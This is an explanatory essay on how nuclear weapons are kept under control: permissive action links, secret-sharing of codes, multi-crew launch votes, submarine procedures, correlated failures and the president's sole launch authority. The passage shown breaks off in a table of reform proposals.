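While NATO governments argued over a shared fleet, American engineers were fitting locks to the weapons already on allied aircraft and missiles. The locks could make a bomb useless to an allied squadron that seized it.

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a permissive action link (PAL) requires a coded input before the circuits that prepare a weapon for arming will work. It is meant to "delay" anyone who tries to cause a detonation without authority, while making authorized use easier. The delay gives security forces time to regain control of a lost weapon, which the Department orders them to do immediately.

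A permissive action link (PAL) moves the power to permit a weapon's use to whoever holds the code. The lock does not itself require two people. Whether one officer or several hold the code depends on the rules for storing and sending codes. The two-person rule still applies around a locked weapon, because the lock does not stop a lone technician from damaging it.

### A safety switch that became a lock

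The PAL began as a way to prevent accidents. In a statement on nuclear launch authority, Feaver (2017) explained that US weapons carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon goes through the spin, change of altitude and other physical effects of its intended use. A bomb dropped in a storeroom doesn't meet those conditions. But soldiers would have carried atomic demolition munitions to their targets and set a timer, so a sensor would have had no distinctive motion to detect.

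Donald Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented a switch that could fill this gap, according to Stevens. It sat inside the weapon and completed a circuit only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. At that stage the pulses only had to form a pattern that an electrical fault was unlikely to produce, so the pattern didn't have to be secret. With a secret pattern, the switch could prevent unauthorized use as well as accidents. Two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described the work to Harold Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960, before his tour of the NATO bases.

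Sandia nevertheless kept safety and use control in separate hardware and gave them to separate engineering groups, because one switch could not do both jobs. A safety device should block the circuit for as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. A lock should open soon after a valid authorization arrives, so that it doesn't delay the crew. When the Department of Defense later called use control and safety "inseparable", it meant that engineers must check how a lock affects safety.

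### Kennedy's order

Three high-level committees studied the new hardware in 1961 and 1962, and some of the studies concluded that ordinary security measures were enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe already safe enough. The military services also objected to the original name, "prescribed action link", and insisted on "permissive", which suggests a device that lets a commander act.

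Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, set out the options in a May 1962 memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably give decisive protection against a single psychotic individual. He wrote that they would also deter American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or a battle, but could not guarantee that a weapon would be useless to a foreign power that had seized it by force. That guarantee would require engineers to develop weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. He left aside whether a lock would meet the legal requirement for American control.

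Wiesner replied to the concern about readiness that the locks were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. A weapon would fail if its code never arrived, but a headquarters that could send an order to fire could also send the code. If relying on this became too risky in a crisis, commanders could give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon. This would restore the readiness that existed before the locks, but also the old weakness, because anyone who could threaten the custodian might get the code. The locks could therefore provide strong control or almost none, depending on who held the code.

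The cheapest of Wiesner's five options, at about $3 million, covered the Jupiter missiles and the allied aircraft kept on quick alert. The widest, at about $23 million, covered all the weapons the United States had sent to NATO forces in Europe, including those held by American units and those on aircraft carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose the widest on 6 June 1962, so the locks would restrain American officers as well as allies. He signed the order four months before the Cuban missile crisis began, although *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter by the computer-security researcher Ross Anderson, presents it as a response to the crisis.

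Wiesner's plan included no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield missile. Its size and possible deployment near the front made a lock hard to design, but also made the weapon easier to steal.

### Who holds the code

Cotter and Smith went to Europe to help US officers devise a system for managing and releasing the codes. Rules for releasing codes can require several people's approval to unlock a weapon. Under the NATO procedure that the Department of Defense described in 1996, NATO commanders authorize the allied unit's mission and American commanders authorize the custodians to hand over the weapon. The custodians may transfer it only after a valid order has arrived through both chains of command.

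A technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn its code, so, as Anderson explains, the designers couldn't safely use one code for every weapon. But a president could hardly send thousands of separate codes during a war. The designers needed a code for each small batch of weapons, and a way to derive those codes from a master code without letting someone who learned a batch code work back to the master. US systems now use public-key cryptography for this, a family of methods in which one calculation is easy and its reverse is impractical without a secret number.

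Another way to involve several people is to make sure that nobody knows the whole code. The simple method is to give two officers six digits each of a 12-digit code, but a dishonest officer would then have only a million possibilities to try instead of a trillion. It is safer to give each officer a 12-digit number chosen so that the two add up to the code, ignoring any thirteenth digit. Neither officer can then learn anything about the code from their own number.

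In 1979 the mathematicians George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a more general method for enforcing a threshold rule (k-of-n). Suppose the code is 4 and any two of five officials should be able to recover it. Someone draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 4, such as *y* = 4 + 3*x*, and gives each official a different point on it, such as (1, 7) or (2, 10). Any two points determine the line, so two officials can find where it crosses the axis. One official alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. The method still depends on the person or machine that draws the line, since drawing it requires the code.

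Anderson links this mathematics to a fear that grew in the late 1970s: a Soviet strike could kill the president and every lawful successor, leaving nobody able to release any surviving weapons. Dividing a backup code among several commanders would let them release the weapons together without letting any one of them do so alone.

None of these arrangements controls what happens after the weapon is unlocked. According to War on the Rocks, permissive action links (PALs) are intended to protect weapons in storage and transit, and the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

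### Better locks, slowly installed

The early locks were crude. Wiesner proposed mechanical combination locks as a stopgap for some bombs that engineers could not quickly refit. Later devices used longer codes and gave commanders more choice over which weapons to unlock. Public accounts differ on some details of the main types of lock.

| Type | Length of code | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Physically blocked access to the weapon or to part of its arming system |
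| Category A | 4 digits | Missile crews unlocked a switch in the warhead with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Aircrews could unlock a bomb from the cockpit, and later versions limited the number of wrong tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Each weapon accepted several codes, so one message could unlock a chosen group |
| Category F | 12 digits | Used a longer code and more electronics |

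A Category C also existed, but it may have been only a later version of Category B.

The limit on wrong tries matters as much as the length of the code. If a hypothetical lock allowed ten guesses, someone guessing a four-digit code would have a one in a thousand chance of opening it, compared with one in a hundred billion for a 12-digit code.

The designers worried more about someone bypassing a lock than guessing its code. Feaver (1987), in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a history of PALs that he edited with Peter Stein, distinguished between the two and considered bypassing the harder problem. In 1961 the weapons laboratory at Livermore began working on a design that would make a weapon unusable if anyone tampered with its lock. According to Stevens, Livermore threatened that year to withdraw its support from a joint safety report unless the report recommended research on tamper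 resistance. Sandia conceded, and later took over the design.

By 1964 the laboratories had shown that the approach could work. With the Category D and F locks, too many wrong codes or tampering would disable the weapon until the factory rebuilt it. Feaver and Stein reported a belief that even an expert with the drawings and the resources of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. Outsiders can't check this because the designs are secret, and the official definition mentions only a delay.

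Installation was slow despite the urgency in Washington. Stevens dates the first kits to 1961, but Wiesner wrote in May 1962 that production had not begun, so any early kits were probably few. The Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO programme the top rating. That August, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on locks for the main US land-based missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. In November, Kennedy (1963) was still asking for a summary of the procedures for the locks.

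Many officers resented the programme. They felt civilians had forced the locks on them, and the batteries and chargers were unreliable at first. Two Sandia engineers worked with the troops in Europe to fix the faults, but Stevens found that some officers still resented the programme decades later.

The locks also had a military advantage that helped win officers over. In a crisis, commanders want to move weapons out of a few vulnerable stores, and they can disperse locked weapons with less fear of losing control of them. A lock can therefore help keep weapons available for authorized use ("always") as well as prevent unauthorized use ("never"), despite what the Joint Chiefs had argued.

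In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US secretary of defense learned that many battlefield weapons still lacked PALs. Installing them took about two more years. By around 1977, American bombers and land-based missiles had coded systems too, although the missile codes were reportedly set to zeros at first. These systems differ from a PAL inside a warhead; the one for land-based missiles, for example, prevents the launch. As late as 1981, about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks, the stopgap from 1962.

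### American submarines

Until 1997, US Navy submarine crews could launch their missiles without an external code. They had to match a value in the launch order against a sealed copy on board. This helped them authenticate the order, but they already had everything they physically needed to launch.

Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain, explained the Navy's reasoning in an article for the Naval Submarine League. For years, officers had successfully argued that a launch was so complicated, and needed so many people, that an outside code would be redundant. A submarine at sea was also a poor target for thieves, no foreign troops had custody of its weapons, and communicating with it was difficult.

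In 1992, a government commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended that missile submarine crews keep a critical component in a safe that they could open only with a combination sent from outside. The Navy chose the commanding officer's launch key as the component. It installed the system, known as the Trident Coded Control Device, on every missile submarine in the summer of 1997 and brought it fully into use on 1 October. Lyman does not consider it a PAL, because it locks up one component and the individual missiles and warheads have no coded locks.

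The always/never dilemma shaped the design. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so a single jammed lock can't prevent an authorized launch. The team that sets the combination on shore works in two groups, and each group knows only half of it. The crew derives the combination from a value in the launch message while other preparations continue. The Navy had required that the new system not lengthen the message or delay the launch.

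Lyman insists that fear of a rogue crew was not the reason for the change, and that the commission rejected that argument. He emphasizes the benefit to an honest captain, who now has a second sign that an order is genuine. Separate organisations create and deliver the authentication value and the combination, and only the highest levels of command hold both. Lyman was defending his own service, so he had reason to play down the safe's other benefit, which is that it would obstruct a rogue crew whatever its designers intended.

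The objection about communications is also much weaker under the 1997 system. If every launch requires a message from outside, a submarine that can't receive the code can't receive the order either. The code is a serious obstacle only if the government wants crews to be able to launch without a message.

### Britain's reliance on procedure

Britain does want its submarine crews to have that ability. It bought the Trident weapon system from the United States, and the American designers had to avoid changing any equipment that the two navies shared. But the British government did not want to depend on a code from outside, as the American approach did. According to Anderson, it worried that a commander could be unable to arm his missiles if everyone entitled to release them had been killed.

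British submarines keep the arming material in safes that their own officers control, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire. An enemy would therefore gain less by destroying the government in London, since the submarine could still retaliate. But because nobody on shore can withhold a code, protection against misuse depends on the officers' discipline and on their checking one another.

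The British government has said little in public about coded locks on its nuclear weapons. Lord Kennet asked in Parliament whether Britain's Trident missiles would have coded devices and whether those would be under exclusive British control (Hansard, 1995). Lord Henley answered for the government that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" and declined to discuss the details.

### What made the lock work

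A PAL is hard to get around because it is built into the weapon it controls. If someone takes a bomb from its guards and its base, the lock goes with it. Wiesner saw this in 1962, when he recommended that engineers build a lock into the electronics of every future weapon. The president could decide later whether to use the locks.

The lock is also more effective because nobody can copy a nuclear weapon. If a thief disables a stolen bomb in a failed attempt to unlock it, there is no duplicate to try next. Making another would take plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a specialized factory. Model weights can be copied perfectly, which matters for proposals to put similar locks on AI chips.

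Finally, the US government alone controlled the production of American nuclear weapons. A single civilian agency, now the National Nuclear Security Administration, designs and makes them all, while the Department of Defense has custody of them for most of their lives. Kennedy could therefore order locks for every American weapon in NATO, and an ally that disliked the locks could not get an unlocked version from another American supplier. The United States could not require locks on weapons that other countries made. It offered to share lock technology with the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but the Soviets were not interested.

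## How many launch crews must agree

The launch order sent to American land-based missile crews includes the unlock code, but a crew with a valid code still can't launch alone. The two officers in an underground launch control centre must turn their keys together, and a second crew elsewhere must do the same. Five crews share each group of 50 missiles, and any two of them are enough to launch, so the system is a threshold rule.

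### From the Pentagon to the key turn

After a president has chosen a strike plan and proved their identity, the Pentagon's war room writes an Emergency Action Message, the coded order to launch. Knight-Boyle reports that it is about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, unlock codes for the weapons, and authentication codes that help crews check whether the order is genuine.

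Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, explained in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that the war room normally sends this message straight to the firing crews. Senior commanders receive it at the same time, so they can't approve or reject it beforehand. If one of them tried to cancel the launch, the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.

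In the timeline for responding to a Russian missile attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), launch crews have about two minutes to check the order and prepare their missiles. The order goes out 18 to 20 minutes after the Russian launch. The first American missiles leave their silos at minute 22, and Russian warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a crew would have carried out a launch order at Delta One, a launch control centre that is now a historic site. An alarm would have sounded and a coded message come over the speaker. After verifying the message, the officers would have opened a small red safe, taken out two keys and strapped themselves into their chairs. The commander would have called out the codes one character at a time while the deputy repeated them, and then both would have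 turned their keys at the same time. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

Crews check the order against a sealed authenticator, a card of codes that they keep in a locked safe. If the codes match, they assume that the president gave the order. But Blair points out that the war room and its backup command centres hold all the codes in the message, so a match shows only that the order came from an authorized command centre.

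The crew next enters the number of the strike plan, which aims the missiles at their targets. In peacetime the missiles point at the open ocean. The crew also enters the unlock code. An Air Force officer compares this step to cocking a pistol in *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese for the missile wing in Wyoming. At the time given in the order, the two officers simultaneously turn their keys and a set of other switches.

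Crews did not always need a code from outside. Blair (2015) wrote that until 1977 the unlock panel in each launch centre already showed the code, eight zeros, and that the launch checklist had no step for entering a different one. The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair replied by citing a 1973 technical manual that gave eight zeros as the panel's normal setting.

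Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, supports his main point whatever the digits of the code were. It records that the command removed the code from the launch centres and arranged to send it in the launch order instead. The command did this so that one officer could sleep during a shift. A sleeping officer can't watch a colleague, so requiring a code from outside made up for relaxing the two-person rule.

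### Two votes from five crews

A missile launches only after two different crews each send what the Air Force calls a launch vote. A crew sends its vote with a successful key turn. Each of the five crews in a squadron normally controls ten missiles but can send its vote to any of the squadron's 50, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (2016).

Either officer can withhold a crew's vote, so the number of refusals needed to stop a launch depends on which crews the refusing officers belong to. Knight-Boyle notes that six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch. This would happen if they made up three whole crews, because the other two crews could still vote. But four refusals, each in a different crew, would leave the squadron with only one vote. Even then, an airborne command centre could supply the second vote needed to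 launch.

The case for involving more than two people predates the first Minuteman. In 1961, a committee of scientists and officials chaired by the aerospace executive James Fletcher reviewed the missile's safety. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) noted that Strategic Air Command required two people for almost any operation, but the committee thought this might not be enough for Minuteman because one mistake could launch 50 missiles at once.

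One option was to station an officer beside every silo, with a switch that cut power to the parts needed for launch. The planned force had 600 silos, and the extra staff would have doubled the missile's operating cost over five years. The staff would also have needed shelters as strong as the silos. The Air Force's missile developers warned that people might relax other precautions if they trusted the officer at the silo. Sagan later made a similar argument about redundancy. The committee thought good training could prevent this, but it settled on a cheaper compromise, a separate enabling system that crews would operate from the existing launch centres.

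### How one crew can delay a launch, or survive alone

In the 1961 design, a crew could withhold its vote, and it could also send an inhibit command to hold the missiles if another launch centre sent a launch command that seemed wrong. This was meant to stop a pair of officers from launching missiles by mistake, in confusion or out of disloyalty.

The inhibit command would also have let a disloyal crew block a genuine order, so the designers arranged for a second launch command, from a different centre, to start the countdown anyway. One crew could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it. The current system seems to follow the same principle. Wiese reports that several launch centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch.

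The U.S. Air Force committee found a flaw in the inhibit command. After one crew sent a launch command and another stopped it, the missiles stayed one vote away from launch until someone reset them at each silo. The committee feared that crews across the squadron, by then expecting a real order, would be "quite trigger happy". It recommended that the system reset itself after a short delay. Another proposal would have made every launch command expire, for example after five minutes. Any threshold rule needs a limit of this kind, because votes from two separate incidents don't amount to agreement.

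A rule that requires two votes also fails if an attack leaves only one crew alive. Under the 1961 design, a lone surviving crew could launch the whole squadron after waiting six hours. The wait would presumably have given other crews time to stop a colleague acting alone in peacetime. Under one proposal to remove the delay, the surviving centre would have sent the others a status request, and if none replied, the missiles would have accepted its launch command without a second vote. This would have allowed a faster response, but the other crews might have been alive and unable to reply because of a damaged cable.

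Accounts of the present system emphasize aircraft instead. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes a report that crews must respond to a prompt from the missile system every six hours. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the missiles become ready to receive a launch command from an aircraft. If the underground crews are lost, the launch decision therefore passes to another set of people, not to a machine.

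### The submarine procedure

A missile submarine may be out of contact with other crews and must be able to fire by itself, so its checks involve several people on one vessel. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. She takes this list from an earlier study by Jeffrey Lewis and Bruno Tertrais, not from a Navy document.

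The submarine's officers authenticate the order under two-person control. The Naval Submarine League article describes the procedure used before the Navy introduced its coded safe in 1997. If the message was exact in format, its codes matched and it made sense in the circumstances, the captain announced over the loudspeakers that higher authority had directed the release of nuclear weapons. The executive officer made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. Weapons staff had to hear both before they prepared to launch.

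Unusually, the captain had to consider whether the message made sense given what else was happening in the world, as well as whether the codes matched. The Navy also used different words for drills, so that no exercise involved announcing the release of nuclear weapons. In a shortened drill that PBS NewsHour watched on the USS *Pennsylvania*, the crew simulated launching three missiles, and the weapons officer held the firing trigger.

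If a launch from the submarine requires all four people, any one of them can stop it. If each person independently had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of failing to act on a valid order, the launch would fail about 19 per cent of the time. That is high for one vessel, but other submarines would have received the order too. A submarine is also hard to find, so its crew can use a slower procedure than crews whose missiles sit in known silos. Blair writes that if an order came without an earlier increase in alert, the submarines would surface to confirm it. He estimates that they could fire about 15 minutes after the president's order, compared with less than five for the missiles in silos.

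### The arithmetic of two out of five

The probability that at least *k* of *n* crews will vote, if each does so independently with probability *p*, is

P(at least *k* votes) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* crews from *n*, so there are ten ways to choose two crews from five. The rest of each term is the chance that a particular set of *i* crews votes to launch and the others do not. The sum of the terms is the chance that enough crews vote to launch.

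In this example, which uses invented figures, each of five crews has a 0.0001 chance of voting without a valid order within a period short enough for the votes to count together, and a 0.05 chance of failing to vote when a valid order arrives. The chance of a wrongful launch is the formula's value when *p* is 0.0001. The chance that a valid order fails is one minus the formula's value when *p* is 0.95.

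| Votes required | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance that a valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.00003 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00000000001 | 0.001 |
| 4 of 5 | Practically zero | 0.02 |
| 5 of 5 | Practically zero | 0.23 |

Requiring a second vote makes a wrongful launch about 5,000 times less likely. It also makes a valid order about 100 times more likely to fail, but the chance of that is still only one in 33,000. Requiring all five votes would make almost one in four valid orders fail, and the risk of a wrongful launch is already tiny with two.

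The table assumes that all five crews are alive, which makes requiring three votes look better than it would after an attack. If only three crews survived, a two-vote rule would fail less than 1 per cent of the time, while a three-vote rule would fail 14 per cent of the time. If only two survived, the three-vote rule could not be met without help from an aircraft. A low threshold therefore suits a force that expects to lose some of its crews. A company or government that expects all its approvers to be available has less reason to copy that threshold.

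Very small probabilities of accidental launch deserve little trust. Minuteman's designers set extremely low limits on the chance of an accidental launch, and a U.S. Air Force committee replied that probabilities that small "have very little meaning". The chance that engineers had missed the worst way the system could fail was much higher than those limits.

### When all the crews make the same mistake

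The formula also assumes that each crew errs independently. Suppose instead that one wrongful vote in ten comes from a cause that affects all five crews, such as a convincing false order. Each crew's 0.0001 chance of a wrongful vote then consists of a 0.00009 chance of an independent error and a 0.00001 chance of an error that all five crews make together.

Under the two-vote rule, the chance that two or more crews make separate errors is about 10 × 0.00009², or 0.00000008. The chance of the shared error is 0.00001, because that one event produces all the votes needed. The total is about 0.00001, roughly a hundred times the figure in the table. Even if shared errors accounted for only one wrongful vote in a thousand, they would still double the risk.

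Requiring more votes would hardly help. With the shared error included, requiring all five would leave the chance of a wrongful launch at 0.00001, while almost a quarter of valid orders would still fail. The only effective remedies are to make the shared error rarer or to add a check that doesn't depend on the same information. The same would be true of five people deciding whether to release an AI model after reading one faulty test report.

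Shared causes can also block a valid order. If one in ten missed votes came from a cause that affected every crew, the two-vote rule would fail about once in 200 valid orders, compared with once in 33,000 if crews missed votes independently.

In October 2010, launch control at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crews isolated the problem and switched control of all 50 to a single launch centre. Air Force experts found no sign of tampering and thought the fault resembled ones at two other bases in the late 1990s. An Air Force spokesman said the missiles could still have carried out their wartime mission because other control systems were available. That may well be right, but having five launch centres did not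 prevent the loss of contact.

The people in the launch centres may be no more independent than the equipment. The U.S. Air Force committee thought it inappropriate to assume that people who worked in similar conditions would act independently. It had no systematic data on launch crews, but noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tended to come in bursts. It also recommended a simple wall between the two officers in each centre, so that one could not coerce the other during a launch.

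Putting a wall between officers doesn't make them interpret the same message differently, because they have similar training and the Air Force screens them for similar qualities. Wiese explains that the Air Force's reliability programme tries to remove both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. This should make both kinds of individual error rarer. But officers who reliably obey orders with valid codes would probably also obey a false order if it carried valid codes.

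Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He did not say how far the error went or what stopped it. Such an order reaches every crew at once, so the safeguard is authentication, not the number of votes required.

Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* warns that adding successive checks can help less than expected. If each of five people misses an error one time in ten, all five can still miss it more often than once in 100,000, because their mistakes may not be independent. At Minot in 2007, the Air Force had five checks that could have revealed the live warheads. Handlers were supposed to inspect the missiles in storage. A ground crew was supposed to wait for that inspection before moving them, and also to look at the warheads through small windows. A control centre was supposed to check the identification numbers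 that a driver called in. The aircraft's navigator was supposed to inspect the missiles before take-off, but he didn't look at the wing that carried the live warheads.

Every check failed on the same day, and the failures were connected. The inspection schedule was out of date, and the airmen had replaced the official procedures with their own informal checklist. A sixth inspector using the same checklist might well have missed the warheads too.

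## Who may give the order to use nuclear weapons

The American president alone decides whether to order the use of nuclear weapons, and can do so even if every adviser objects. This power is called sole authority. At least four officers in two launch centres must turn their keys to launch land-based missiles, but adding more crews would not correct a bad order if the order is genuine.

### How the decision became the president's

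President Truman did not personally order the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. In July 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted a directive listing four possible targets and ordering the Air Force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff approved it. Knight-Boyle concludes that Truman may have broadly authorized the use of the bomb but did not give the final order to carry out the attack. Groves later called Truman's part "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

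Truman took control of the use of atomic bombs on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Japan had just offered to surrender, and Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

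The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a way to restrain the military. In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defense secretary wanted the armed forces to have custody of the bombs. President Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks then, so whoever had one could use it. That September, the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required".

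American presidents also refused to share the decision with allies. In 1943 Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent, but a US law of 1946 ended that arrangement. In 1950 Truman said at a press conference that he was considering using atomic weapons in the Korean War. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask him to promise in writing to consult Britain. Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. NATO's guidelines of 1962 promised that the United States and Britain would consult their allies, but only "if time permits".

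Truman reserved the decision for the president in order to make nuclear use less likely, but defenders of sole authority now mostly argue that one person can respond to an attack faster than a group.

### Permission given in advance

A system that depends on one person fails if an enemy kills that person or cuts their communications. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send the president's orders to its forces. So President Eisenhower gave commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation.

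In April 1956 Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions allowing certain commanders to use nuclear weapons after a major attack if they couldn't reach the president or had no time to try. The second condition was much looser than the first, because the commander would judge whether there was time.

Predelegation increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. In a January 1961 memorandum quoted by Knight-Boyle, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander could start a nuclear war "on his own initiative" if Soviet forces made a major move and the commander couldn't contact the White House. Kennedy left the instructions in place. The coded locks he ordered the next year could not remove this danger, because a lock doesn't stop a commander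 who has both the permission and the code.

From 1957 to 1968, other standing orders, code-named Furtherance, called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. A war with one country could therefore have led to the destruction of the other.

In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing these orders, and he agreed. One of the changes was an instruction to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only. Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions. The last publicly known permission let the head of North American air defence use low-yield weapons over US or Canadian territory under strict conditions. It seems to have ended in 1992.

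General Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits" of predelegation. Better warning and communications also made it easier to withdraw the predelegated authority, since commanders were more likely to reach the president in time. Many details of predelegation remain secret.

### How a president gives the order

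A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase called the "football". It holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. President Carter complained that the original book was too dense for a quick decision, so the military simplified it. A former aide to President Clinton compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president who dislikes every option can ask Strategic Command to plan another, but planning a large attack would take too long in a crisis.

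The president proves their identity by reading a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit". This code doesn't unlock any weapon, though people often call it "the nuclear codes". After President Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw his card away with his clothes, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish. President Clinton reportedly lost his card for months. A president without a card might have trouble ordering even a justified launch.

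If sensors detect an apparent attack, officers start an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people until the president joins. It becomes a nuclear decision conference once the president wants to discuss strike options. The officer in charge of the Pentagon's war room runs it, and the head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options. Other advisers may be unreachable, and the president doesn't have to consult them.

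General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the conference's purpose in a 2021 memorandum cited by the Congressional Research Service. The conference authenticates the president's orders and makes sure that the president is "fully informed" about the consequences, but the participants don't vote.

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between cases in which the military wakes the president and cases in which the president wakes the military. In the first, missiles appear to be on the way and the president has only minutes to respond. In the second, the president wants to use nuclear weapons first and nothing forces a quick decision, so staff in the war room could take time to ask why and bring in other officials.

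Greg Weaver, a former senior nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that a president can't start a nuclear war just "because you feel like it". He was more worried about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when there is already a plausible reason to discuss nuclear weapons and the law gives the president more room. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only legal limits on first use are the laws of armed conflict, which require an attack to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish military targets from civilians. Weaver said that killing 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if someone could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

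### What Major Hering asked

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a veteran pilot who was training for missile command, asked his superiors how he would know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off duty and later discharged him for his "mental and moral reservations", according to *America should not rule out using nuclear weapons first* (2019).

Hering could not have answered his question by authenticating the order, because authentication shows only that an authorized command centre sent it. The codes would still match if the president were drunk or had acted on a false alarm. An order could include reasons, but a crew in a bunker could not check them and would have about two minutes to consider them.

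The Air Force had good reason not to let crews judge launch orders for themselves. If officers fired only when they agreed with an order, an enemy might hope that enough of them would refuse. But if crews can't judge the order, someone with more information has to, and in the US system that leaves the senior officers in the command centres.

These officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and they could be punished severely for a mistake. The penalty for disobeying a lawful order can be five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal.

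A lawful order can still be a terrible mistake. Military lawyers review strike options in advance, but they can't know when a president will choose one or on what evidence. An officer who thought a lawful order was foolish could advise against it but would have no legal right to block it.

### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials worried about a president's behaviour have twice tried to add their own check. In 1974 President Nixon was drinking heavily and behaving erratically as he approached resignation. His defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told military officials to get approval from Schlesinger himself or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon gave a nuclear launch order.

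Milley took a similar step near the end of President Trump's first term, around the time of the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He told officers involved in nuclear command to call him if they received a launch order from the president. He also called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack.

Schlesinger was asking for a veto. Milley's instruction was easier to reconcile with normal procedure, since the chairman of the Joint Chiefs already takes part in the decision conference. Milley later told Congress that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not to the chain of command for a launch. By that description, he could advise the president and pass on information but could not stop an order.

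Knight-Boyle points out that officers in the launch chain had no obligation to follow either man's instruction. Even if the officers had called, Schlesinger or Milley might have had no legal or practical way to stop the launch. Neither president ordered a launch, so the arrangements were never tested. The arrangements also depended on the right person holding the job and being suspicious enough to act.

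### Who decides in other countries

Governments elsewhere also face the always/never dilemma. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, compare how nuclear-armed states authorize use.

Some countries let one leader order the use of nuclear weapons, and others leave the decision to a group. The American president, the British prime minister and the French president can each authorize nuclear use alone. India gives the decision to a political council chaired by the prime minister, and Pakistan gives it to a body of civilian and military leaders. Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff reportedly have command briefcases, as the president does, but it isn't publicly clear whether the president needs their agreement.

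A council's existence doesn't prove that its members could overrule its chair. India has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a government that doesn't plan to launch within minutes can more easily wait for a meeting. India's example is therefore more relevant to an American first strike than to a response to incoming missiles.

### Proposals for a second approval

In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. In January 2025, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. Representative Scott Peters introduced a narrower bill that May. It would require the secretary of defense to certify the decision to congressional leaders within the seven days before a strike, according to congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike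 Security Act of 2025* (2025). Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security experts, proposed in 2017 that both the secretary of defense and the attorney general certify an order.

| Proposal | Whose approval the president would need | What they would approve | Main exceptions |
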